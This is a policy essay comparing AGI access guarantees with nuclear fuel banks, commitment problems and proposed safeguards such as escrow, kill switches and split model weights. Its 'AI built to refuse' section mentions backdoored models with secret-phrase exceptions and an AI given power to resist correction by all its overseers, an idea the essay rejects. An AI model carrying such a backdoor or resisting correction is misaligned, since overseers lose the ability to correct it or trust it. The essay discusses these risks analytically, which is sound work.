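The IAEA owns a fuel bank at Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for it, on condition that governments gave another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway did so. The last uranium arrived in December 2019 (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). Russia has its own reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, and the US Department of Energy announced a third, the American Assured Fuel Supply, in the Federal Register (2011).

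| | IAEA bank | Angarsk | American Assured Fuel Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open since | 2019 | 2010 | 2011 |
| Planned stock of LEU | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes |
| Reloads, at 30 tonnes each | 3 | 4 | 7 to 8 |
| Cost or value | $150 million, including running costs until 2036 | About $250 million in 2010 | Made from 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium |
| Who paid | Voluntary donors | Russia | The United States |
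| Who decides on release | The IAEA's Director General | The Director General, who then asks Russia to deliver | The US Energy Secretary, with the State Department's agreement |
| What the customer pays | The full cost of restocking | The market price | The market price |

A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor replaces about a third of its fuel every 12 to 18 months. The IAEA's 90 tonnes would fill one such reactor or reload it three times, enough to run it for three to four and a half years. But the 96 large American reactors use about 2,000 tonnes a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), so they would use the whole stock in 16 days. The bank is meant for a country with one or two reactors that is in a dispute with its supplier, and it would make little difference in a worldwide shortage.

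The IAEA sells low-enriched uranium from its bank only as a last resort. A country must show that exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and that it can't buy the uranium elsewhere. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement and no unresolved inspection issue before the IAEA's board, and the IAEA must have concluded that the country hasn't diverted declared nuclear material. The country can use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further or export it.

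The Russian reserve at Angarsk has similar conditions. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* explains that the board doesn't vote on each request. Russia sends the uranium to St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes ownership and immediately transfers it to the customer. This gives a country some protection if it has quarrelled with the United States or France, but much less if it has quarrelled with Russia. Ukraine voted for the reserve in 2009 but could hardly have relied on it after Russia invaded in 2022.

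Foreign customers of the American reserve have to buy through a US company with an export licence, and the US government has to judge that they have "good nonproliferation credentials". The reserve could help a country whose supplier had gone bankrupt, or one that Russia had cut off, but probably not one that the US government wanted to pressure.

### Can an unused reserve work?

The plant's operator said nobody had requested uranium from the IAEA bank since it opened (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). There is no public record of a foreign country drawing on the other two reserves either.

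A reserve might still discourage threats, because a supplier gains less by threatening a customer who could get fuel elsewhere. Deposit insurance works in much the same way, since savers who trust it don't rush to withdraw their money. World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* makes the more modest claim that a reserve may give some comfort to countries that worry a great deal about losing their fuel, however unlikely that is.

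But the reserves would also sit unused if they made no difference, because the ordinary market has kept reactors running. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, doubted that anyone would ever need the IAEA bank. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said nobody had explained why governments would deny fuel to a country that kept its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. His objection is partly addressed by the rules, under which the Director General decides on each request. However, the same governments sit on the IAEA's board and could make the country ineligible by opening an inspection issue there.

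A country that gave up enrichment because of a fuel reserve would be better evidence, and the United Arab Emirates comes closest. In 2009 it promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium, and it gave $10 million to the IAEA bank. But it made the promise ten years before the bank had any fuel, and in 2012 it signed fuel contracts with six companies. Competition among suppliers probably reassured it more than the prospect of a 90-tonne fuel reserve in Kazakhstan. The United States also assured it that no other country in the Middle East would get more favourable terms.

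### The fear of a permanent customer class

Many developing countries suspected that fuel banks would permanently divide the world into countries that enriched uranium and countries that bought it. In June 2009 the Group of 77 told the IAEA's board (Group of 77, 2009) that supply guarantees should not discourage states from developing their own fuel cycle, meaning the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

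The group also objected that a country could receive LEU and still be unable to run its reactor. Reactors burn fuel assemblies made from LEU, often to a design that belongs to the reactor's manufacturer, and the country might have no factory to make them. The group added that a supplier that cut off fuel for political reasons could blame a technical or commercial problem, then try to block the release of fuel from the reserve. It also thought it unfair to exclude a country because of an open inspection report, since some reports had been based on allegations.

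Others thought the conditions were too lax. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, argued in a Carnegie Endowment article that supply should also depend on the agency finding no sign of a possible proliferation concern. An AGI project would face the same disagreement over which states count as in good standing. A loose test might let through a state that was secretly training a frontier model, but under a strict one a state could lose its supply over an unproven accusation.

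By 2010 the bank's supporters had conceded the main point by dropping any demand that recipients renounce enrichment. Under the IAEA's plan, receiving low-enriched uranium "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, reports that the board approved the plan that December by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The board had approved the Russian reserve a year earlier by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions.

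However, the concession didn't win over the earlier opponents. Of the eight countries that had voted against the Russian reserve, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained on the IAEA bank, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. India, which had abstained on the reserve, voted for the bank. It wasn't eligible to receive any fuel but said it wanted to take part as a supplier.

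A country can now qualify for the IAEA's fuel and still build an enrichment plant, so the bank can't show whether guaranteed supply would persuade countries to give up enrichment. Forethought's draft is much closer to Bush's 2004 proposal. Non-members would give up unapproved frontier training, as Bush wanted countries to give up enrichment, and the ban on selling them frontier chips resembles his proposed ban on selling enrichment equipment. Developing countries' reaction to Bush's proposal suggests that many would resent these terms, even if they needed the AI enough to accept them.

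### Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. The 30-year agreement required India to run the plant on American fuel alone. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Four years later the US Congress passed a law that allowed nuclear exports only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused to open all of its sites.

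President Carter sent one more shipment in 1980, after the Senate voted, by a margin of two, not to block it. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over the supply. France later adopted the same inspection rule as the United States and stopped supplying fuel too. India then got fuel from China and Russia.

India had used foreign help with civilian nuclear energy to make an explosive, so Washington had good reason to tighten its rules. But Tarapur was open to inspectors, and India could reasonably say that it had kept the terms it signed. Congress had added a new condition 15 years into a 30-year agreement, and no American court or neutral body could force the deliveries to continue.

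The cutoff did not change India's policy. Tarapur produced only a small part of the country's electricity, and other suppliers eventually filled the gap, so India was dependent for a time but did not become subordinate. With this experience in mind, India got the United States to support a strategic fuel reserve when the two countries negotiated a new nuclear agreement in 2006. The reserve would protect Indian reactors for their whole working lives. If supplies still failed, the two governments would bring together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain.

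### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Iran tried to secure nuclear fuel by taking a stake in a foreign supplier. In 1973, France and several European partners founded Eurodif, a consortium to build a large enrichment plant at Tricastin, in southern France. The Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant and took 40 percent of a holding company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. This gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 percent, and Iran expected to receive a tenth of the plant's output.

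After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later asked for the loan back, and then for enriched uranium too. France refused to deliver any, eventually arguing that the contract had expired. Under a 1991 settlement, France repaid the loan with interest, a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its indirect stake in Eurodif but never received any enriched uranium from it.

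Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that their country must enrich uranium at home. The argument is weakened by the fact that Iran withdrew from the arrangement first. Iran also began buying centrifuge technology secretly in 1987, and Russia has supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr. But the case does show that a shareholding gives little security of supply when the plant is in another country. Iran got its money back because a court or a negotiator can settle a debt years later, but a late settlement doesn't help a country whose reactor needs fuel now. A country with shares in an AGI project would have the same problem if all the data centres were on other members' territory.

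The idea of a shared plant returned in the spring of 2025, when Oman was mediating talks between Iran and the United States. According to press reports, negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and some of its Arab neighbours, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, under IAEA inspection. They disagreed about where to put the plant, because Iran insisted on having it on its own soil and the United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end.

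The location mattered because whoever hosts a plant can keep it running if the partnership breaks down. A plant in Iran would have left the partners relying on Iranian promises, while one abroad would have exposed Iran to a repeat of Eurodif. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. American aircraft bombed Iran's main enrichment sites on 22 June, and the consortium was never formed. A year later, negotiators were discussing what to do with the uranium Iran had already enriched, which Kazakhstan had indicated it would help store. RFE/RL reports that Iran was reluctant to hand over the stockpile because it saw it as leverage.

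### Why AI is harder to bank

Low-enriched uranium can be stored for decades in steel cylinders, and a reactor that has just refuelled can run for a year or more without another delivery. Diplomats therefore have time to settle a dispute, or at least find another seller. Customers of a hosted AI model may have only hours, as they did when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026.

Reactor operators also have several suppliers, though GAO cites an estimate that four companies hold more than 99 percent of the world's enrichment capacity and that one of them, a Russian company, holds about 40 percent. Changing supplier can be slow even for a rich country. The United States got about a fifth of its low-enriched uranium from Russia in 2024, and when it banned these imports that year, it allowed exceptions until the end of 2027. Still, the other three companies could expand, whereas an AGI monopoly would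 leave excluded states with no alternative supplier.

Uranium doesn't become obsolete either. LEU from 2019 will work as well in 2035 as a fresh batch, but a stored AI model falls behind newer ones. If an AI reserve received a six-month-old model every six months, its best model would be six to twelve months behind the frontier. A year into a cutoff, it would be 18 to 24 months behind, and the dispute over Tarapur lasted much longer than a year. For now, most countries would gain little from such a reserve because they can download more recent open-weight models. A ban on rival training would make the reserve much more valuable.

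AI is easier than nuclear fuel to supply from a shared bank in one respect, because a single set of model weights could serve every country that had the chips to run it. Nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out, and ninety tonnes of LEU can fill only one reactor.

### What an AI reserve would hold

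A reserve that held only model weights would repeat the mistake that the Group of 77 saw in the fuel banks, which offer low-enriched uranium to countries that need fuel assemblies. A useful reserve would also need chips, electricity, the software that connects the model to its users, and engineers who had practised switching hospitals and ministries over to it. The $150 million that donors gave the IAEA would buy 5,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. If one copy of the model needed 16 chips, the reserve could run about 310 copies. Those copies might keep essential services going in a small country, but they would be far too few for India, and AGI might need many more chips per copy.

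The IAEA bank can be small because its designers expected a supplier to cut off one customer at a time. In June 2026 the US government shut out every foreign customer at once. An AI reserve would have to cope with a cutoff on that scale, so governments would probably need to limit it to services such as hospitals, payments and power grids, and agree beforehand how to divide the computing time.

The weights would be much more dangerous to hand over than reactor fuel. A country would have to enrich LEU further to make a bomb, and inspectors can measure how far it has gone. No comparable line separates safe models from dangerous ones, and a model good enough to run a tax office might also help someone attack one. The reserve could keep the weights in guarded data centres in a few neutral countries and serve users over the internet, which would let it block misuse, but its customers would then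 depend on the host countries. Kazakhstan's bank has a similar problem because the country is landlocked, and the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China.

Somebody would also have to decide when to open the reserve. Laura Holgate, a former American ambassador, asked whether the IAEA's board, its Director General or a panel of arbitrators should judge if a fuel customer was in good standing. She noted that some states might want a guaranteed, pre-approved right to draw on a reserve before relying on it. For AI, advance approval would be close to essential. A reactor might be able to wait three months for a panel's decision, but a hospital would need its AI service back the same day. The reserve could open automatically once a country's access had been down for, say, 24 hours, and close only if independent arbitrators found that the country had broken the training ban.

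Britain proposed a different kind of guarantee, which could accompany a reserve. In the model agreement published by the IAEA, the supplier's government undertakes not to interrupt supply or make "any additional demands" beyond international obligations and its published export standards. This addresses subordination directly, since a government that signed it could refuse a country LEU for breaking its inspection agreement, but not for raising a tariff. The equivalent for AI would forbid the project's members from attaching new conditions to API access, though such a promise, unlike a reserve, provides no backup supply.

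Restocking an AI reserve would be the hardest part. The IAEA bought its uranium from two companies, one French and one Kazakh, and could go to others if either refused. The AI reserve could get new models only from the project whose cutoffs it was meant to guard against. The project would therefore have to deposit each model soon after release, before any dispute began, and customers could at least treat a missed deposit as a warning of trouble.

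An AI reserve could also come too late. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes the concern that AI could develop faster than institutions respond, and the fuel bank took 16 years to get from ElBaradei's call to the last delivery to Kazakhstan. Even if an AI reserve took half as long, many countries would have moved their hospitals and tax offices onto the project's API by the time the reserve opened.

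## Whether a dominant project could bind itself to its promises

A reserve of models, a fixed share of compute or a ban on new conditions would help outsiders only if the project's members kept their word for decades. The members might sign in good faith and still break a promise later, because by then they would be much stronger and have little to lose. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

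### Why a growing power's promise is weak

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight even though war destroys things both sides want and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't commit itself not to use its strength later.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A and B share benefits worth 1 a year. Both value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so having everything permanently is worth 10. If they went to war now, each would have an even chance of winning everything, and the fighting would reduce B's payoff by 1, so B would expect 4. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent and stay there. B would then expect only 1 from a war, so A could demand nine-tenths of the benefits and B would have to accept. Even if A gave B everything this year, waiting would be worth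 only 1.9 to B, so B would attack now. Both would have preferred a permanent even split, but B knows that A wouldn't stick to it.

This can happen even if A isn't greedy and B understands A's motives. Fearon points out that B fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack. States outside an AGI project might have the same fear even if they were sure nobody would invade them.

Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such bargains break down when power shifts quickly, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. If state A's chance of winning a war against state B rose by only five percentage points a year until it reached 80 percent, they could avoid war. A would give B 85 percent of the benefits in the first year and five points less each year after that, until B's share reached 60 percent. Once A's chance stopped rising, B would gain nothing more by attacking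 early, and its share would immediately drop to 10 percent. Slow AI progress might therefore prevent a violent breakdown, but outsiders could still lose most of their power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that others would attack first.

The problem is worse when a state gives up something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Fearon says the Finns refused largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A state that gave up frontier training and frontier chips would be making a similar concession, because it would be less able to resist the next demand.

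### When a promise enforces itself

No court could force an AGI project to keep its word, so its members would have to find the promise worth keeping. The theory of repeated games gives a condition for this. Suppose that breaking a promise brings the project a one-time gain, G. Outsiders respond by ending their cooperation, which costs the project L in every later year. Let δ (delta) be the value today of receiving 1 a year from now. The future losses are then worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to L × δ/(1−δ). The project does better by keeping its promise as long as

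G ≤ L × δ/(1−δ).

Suppose the project could gain 50 by taking back the compute it had reserved for outsiders, but would then lose their cooperation for good. If its discount factor δ is 0.9, a permanent yearly loss starting next year is worth δ/(1−δ), or 9, times the yearly amount today. At first the project needs the outsiders' minerals, engineers and chipmaking parts, and would lose 10 a year without them. At that rate the loss is worth 90, so the project does better by keeping its promise. As its own AI and factories replace what outsiders supply, the yearly loss falls to 4, which is worth only 36, and the project does better by breaking its promise.

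| Loss per year | Value of all future losses | Gain from breaking the promise | What the project does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 50 | Keeps it |
| 6 | 54 | 50 | Keeps it |
| 5 | 45 | 50 | Breaks it |
| 4 | 36 | 50 | Breaks it |

The promise fails once the yearly loss from breaking it drops below about 5.6, even if nobody's intentions have changed. A project that saw this coming would still behave well until then. Waiting a year to break the promise would reduce the present value of the gain from 50 to 45, but would avoid a loss worth 9. Outsiders could therefore learn little from years of good behaviour about what the project would do once it no longer needed them.

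Impatience also weakens a promise. If the discount factor δ were 0.8, the future losses would be worth only four times the yearly loss, and the promise would fail even if the yearly loss were 10. Leaders who faced an election, or thought they were in a race, might well discount the future that heavily.

Repeated dealings don't make a promise credible if a single breach can destroy the other side. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A project that could disarm every other state at once would have as little retaliation to fear as a gunslinger whose rival is dead.

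Fearon suggests that the rising state could escape this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack.

### Safeguards and who would hold them

Several proposed safeguards would share out power over an AGI project in a similar spirit. Forethought's draft includes all of those below except escrow.

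| Safeguard | Who would hold it | Whom it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Founders that host them | Founders |
| Shared kill switches | Leaders of the founding countries | Founders |
| Weights split among founders | Founders | Founders |
| Equity | Founders, investors and states in good standing | Outsiders' income, but not their access |
| Interim terms | Whoever takes part in the new talks | Members, and outsiders only if they have a seat |
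| Weights in escrow | An independent body | Outsiders, if the body can act without the project's consent |

The draft would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the US seized the data centres on its territory, its partners would still have the rest. A friendly host such as Canada might keep serving a country that the US wanted to cut off, but only if it could run the model without American help.

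Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several holders, as Forethought suggests, would make that harder. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, while one holder alone learns nothing about it. A more complicated curve can require six holders out of nine. This would stop the US from unlocking the stored weights alone, but it would stop Canada too. It also protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, so its host might be able to copy them then.

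All the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the US tried to take full control. A kill switch deters a breach by adding to the project's expected loss. In the last row of the earlier table, the project gains 50 and loses 36, so the switch would have to add an expected loss of more than 14. If the project would lose 200 when a founder used the switch, the chance of a founder using it would have to be more than 7 percent. A chance that high is believable if the US had seized the whole project, but much less so if the project had only overcharged Ethiopia, because the founder would be destroying its own AI supply and Ethiopia's.

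The switches might also be hard to build. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not shut them down. Forethought concedes that the US might not accept shared switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Equity would give outsiders a claim on the project's profits, but the draft doesn't list dividends among the major decisions. The US could therefore use its 52 percent of the votes to keep all the profits in the project. Members could also freeze a particular country's shares. Bostrom wants his investment model to reduce the risk of expropriation, but governments do freeze foreign assets in serious disputes. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in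 2022. They had a strong reason, but other countries with assets abroad noticed how quickly they could do it.

Interim terms worked well at Intelsat, where the US gave up its majority in the renegotiation it had promised. The 1964 agreements required the US to convene new talks and settled some of the outcome in advance. According to Forethought, the final agreements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, and let all parties contribute to policy. Forethought's draft for AGI sets a date for new talks but doesn't guarantee outsiders anything in them or specify what happens if they fail. If the old terms continued, the US could keep them by refusing to agree to anything else. If they lapsed, along with the ban on rival training, the US would have a much stronger reason to compromise.

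Intelsat's later history is less encouraging. When it became a private company in 2001, governments kept a small organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company maintained global coverage and served countries that relied on it. ITSO depends on the company for money. In 2025, as the satellite operator SES was taking over Intelsat, ITSO complained that Intelsat had underfunded it in recent years, according to a news report in ITSO's *Coodinator References* (2026). ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) explains that a year later ITSO still needed a funding agreement with SES, including for the cost of any future disputes between them. Anyone monitoring an AGI project on behalf of outsiders would need funding that the project couldn't withhold.

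Escrow would help outsiders most. An independent body would hold a copy of each model and release it to the excluded states if the project broke its promises, so the project would lose part of its lead. The US government already has similar protection for some of its own work. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated classified computers without negotiating a usage policy.

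Outsiders would still need chips to run the model. A government that received the weights could also remove the safeguards, so the body might hesitate to punish a broken promise by releasing a model that could help design a virus. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses purpose-built devices that would keep the weights behind a very simple interface. With these, the body could perhaps let outsiders use a model without giving them the weights.

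Outsiders would have to trust any device used to hold the project to its promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this problem for AI chips with a built-in processor that verifies what the chip has done and can restrict what it does next. Two rival blocs could each make one of these processors for the same chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Countries in neither bloc could trust the result as long as the blocs didn't collude. A single AGI project might leave only one bloc, so outsiders would need their own engineers on the design team and in the factory.

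Testing the chips would help, but not enough. If inspectors took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting tampering that affected 1,000 chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that device.

### AI built to refuse

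Forethought's newsletter post on middle powers proposes building the promise into the AI itself, by designing superintelligence to refuse to help the US crush or disempower other states. The US could still become as rich as it liked, and other countries would fall behind economically but keep their sovereignty. The US might not be giving up much, since seizing control of allies isn't an important American goal. In return, other countries would cooperate and not interfere with American data centres.

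The draft treaty contains a weaker version, which says the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. An AI that served all nine founders equally would meet this condition but could still help them dominate everyone else.

Outsiders would need to see the rules that developers had given the AI. They would have to check that training had made the AI follow those rules, with no hidden exception for a user who knew a secret phrase, and that every copy in use was the model they had tested. They would also need to know that the members had no other powerful model without the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring the use of AI is difficult because inspectors must cover every running copy. It suggests keeping the weights at a few sites, under security that other countries can verify, but warns that protecting them against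 the most capable states could take many years. Spreading data centres over many countries would make the weights harder to protect.

A successful inspection would provide little evidence that the rule would still hold the following year. The project's board could order retraining, or its engineers could build a successor without the rule. The US could pass a law requiring either step, or destroy the data centres that ran the AI. Forethought therefore compares verification to predicting who would win a civil war. Governments already put pressure on developers over such limits. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of Washington using economic coercion at home to gain control of frontier AI.

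To make the rule permanent, members would have to give the AI enough political and military power to resist all of them. Nobody could then correct a mistake the developers had made, which is a strong reason not to give it that power. Forethought acknowledges that the idea might seem insane to the US, and thinks a gradual handover is more realistic. Its more immediate suggestions are better: governments should be open about the rules their most powerful AI follows, and military AI should obey international law.

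Forethought also suggests training superintelligence to ensure that middle powers keep equal access to frontier AI. This would address subordination more directly, because a project could pressure a country through prices and delays without attacking it. But the AI would have to judge whether slow service was meant as pressure or just caused by a busy data centre.

### Law, reputation and restraint

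The members might keep their promises without any of these mechanisms. They would mostly be democracies with independent courts and could write outsiders' rights into their own laws. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the US suspended access to Fable in June 2026. A law could give such customers the right to sue.

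How much a treaty protected outsiders would depend on the country whose courts applied it. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did from a missile-defence treaty with Russia in 2002. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions that bind everyone take precedence over ordinary laws. Outsiders would therefore have somewhat better legal protection if a Dutch company ran their service from Dutch data centres, though a Dutch court couldn't make an American supplier send replacement chips.

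Breaking a promise would also damage the members' reputations. Stanford FSI reports that foreign reactions to the June suspension focused more on dependence on the US than on the dangers of the model. A member that cheated on AI might find it harder to make agreements about trade or defence. This harm would be real, but like the loss in the table, it could shrink as the members came to need fewer agreements.

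Voters might restrain their governments too. Forethought cites a survey in which 31 percent of people in the countries most likely to join a project thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 64 percent across all 24 countries surveyed. But people who oppose dictatorship at home won't necessarily make sacrifices for foreigners, and most of the governments that bought up vaccines before COVAX could were democracies.

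The best historical argument for optimism comes from the political scientist John Ikenberry. His *After Victory* (2001) studies how the winners of major wars used their power, particularly in 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argues that a leading state can gain from "strategic restraint", which means accepting institutional limits on its power. Weaker states then have less to fear and are more willing to cooperate, so the leader spends less on coercing them. After 1945 the US committed itself to defending western Europe through NATO, and gave the countries receiving Marshall Plan aid a say in how it was divided. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at such restraint because foreigners can observe their decision-making and try to influence it.

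Critics can reply that the US kept the limits only while they suited it. It had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 those governments held far more dollars than American gold could cover, and President Nixon suspended the exchange without consulting them. The US had kept its promise for a quarter of a century, but broke it when it became too expensive to keep.

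Another, more basic problem with the comparison is that the US in 1945 was unusually powerful and could expect its share of the world economy to fall as Europe and Japan recovered. Ikenberry argues that a leader in this position has good reason to accept institutions that limit it, since they will also protect its interests when it is weaker. An AGI project that expected to keep growing stronger would instead have reason to avoid such limits. If AI progress slowed and the project's members expected others to catch up, they might want fair and lasting rules as much as the US did in 1945, but outsiders would then need them less.

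## How excluded states could keep or gain leverage

States that can't rely on a dominant project's promises can try to reduce the harm a broken promise would do to them or increase the harm it would do to the project. In the earlier bargaining example, a country whose alternative is worth 70 pays 65 for access worth 200. If it raises the alternative to 100, it pays 50 and would lose 50 in a cutoff. If it keeps the alternative at 70 but controls something worth 30 to the supplier, it also pays 50, and each side would lose 80 in a cutoff. A better alternative therefore protects the country if relations break down, while mutual dependence makes a breakdown less likely.

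Most published strategies are for "middle powers", which in this debate usually means advanced economies other than the United States and China.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the best general offer is computing power in exchange for access to AI models. A country would let an American AI company build a large data centre there, and the company would guarantee in writing to offer the same models in that country as in the United States. AI companies are short of computing power to serve their customers, and they might want less exposure to American politics. A big data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build. Leicht thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, within one to two years could probably get these terms. The company might pay for construction, while the country provided land, electricity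 and quick permits. Norway, Canada and Australia could do this more easily than a country with frequent blackouts.

Leicht favours negotiating with companies because Washington tends to bring unrelated subjects into technology deals. A company with a data centre at stake would also have a reason to lobby against export limits. No deal yet included such a guarantee when he spoke.

The June suspension shows a weakness in the idea. Leicht said the suspension was compatible with equal access, since Americans had lost Fable too. But if Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, only they would have lost it. A host country would then have lost the model, and its contract would have been broken. Leicht also expects that host countries would have to meet American security standards to get the most sensitive models, including standards on their ties to China. That would give Washington more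 influence over them.

### The dispute over industrial AI

Leicht also wants countries to connect their factories to American AI. In his example, a model designs a robot component, a factory makes it, and sensors report the results so the model can improve the design. He thinks such a factory might be almost as hard to build as the model, so its owner could keep much of the profit and the AI company would not want to lose the factory. Governments would need to screen foreign takeovers, because owners might sell before realising what their factories would be worth.

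In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that this plan would give away the leverage it is meant to create and move dependency "from the cloud into the factory". The model would need a manufacturer's trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins, and would run on the supplier's computers. Once a factory depended on one model, its owner would have no alternative, and the supplier could take more of the profit whatever the contract said. Caffarra compares this to the European businesses that built on American platforms and expected fair terms because the platforms needed them. Those businesses had little bargaining power because there were two million apps and only two app stores.

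She also argues that Europe does not need the latest American models, because open-weight models have narrowed the gap and European companies already use them. She proposes building industrial AI on European infrastructure.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht responds to this kind of argument by saying that even small differences in AI could decide which companies survive, much as microseconds do in high-frequency trading. A government that pushed its companies towards weaker domestic models could harm the industries it wanted to protect. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies. Leicht also recommends software that lets users switch between models, which partly answers Caffarra's objection.

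The disagreement is about whether a factory could still switch suppliers. Suppose integration gives a country something worth 30 to the supplier. If the country's alternative is still worth 70, its payment falls from 65 to 50. If integration also makes switching so difficult that the alternative is worth only 30, the country pays 70 and would lose 100 in a cutoff. In 2026 a factory can choose among several suppliers, so careful integration seems reasonable. Caffarra's objection would be much stronger under a monopoly, but the open models she prefers would also fall behind.

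### A joint frontier model

Several countries could build frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by an Oxford research group, argues that states without frontier AI must otherwise depend on American or Chinese systems, or limit their use of them and fall behind. It compares a partnership with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national companies, and concludes that only a partnership could reach the frontier and protect sovereignty at a manageable cost.

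The partners would pool computing power, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them have moved to American companies and would have to be willing to leave. Computing power is a bigger problem. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

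Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates a total of about $500 billion over four years, though he calls his figures rough. His total is much higher because it includes everything a competitive AI company would need.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
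| Measures to limit public opposition, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| American AI coding agents | 3 |

If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and that Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably put their relations with Washington first.

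The partners would still need American chips and, at the start, American coding agents. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which the partners would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington stopped the chip sales. Nvidia needs those supplies and might lobby on the partners' behalf. Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay for the project. Forethought advises against it because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

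Supporters and sceptics also disagree about whether a partnership that never reached the frontier would be worthwhile. Abecassis and colleagues say its researchers, data and infrastructure would still be useful. Leicht says a model a few months behind would be pointless, because countries could buy the best American AI if the United States sold it, and second best wouldn't protect them if it didn't. This argument omits the cases in between, such as a supplier that raises its prices or stops service for three weeks, when even a slightly older model would help. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht himself suggested that European allies might jointly keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a fallback.

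### Pooling chokepoints

A cheaper plan is for middle powers to bargain with what they already have. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet this has given the Netherlands little power over Washington. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. The blogger guywj explains in *The Future’s Not Set* that the United States can retaliate in too many other areas, including defence, finance and trade.

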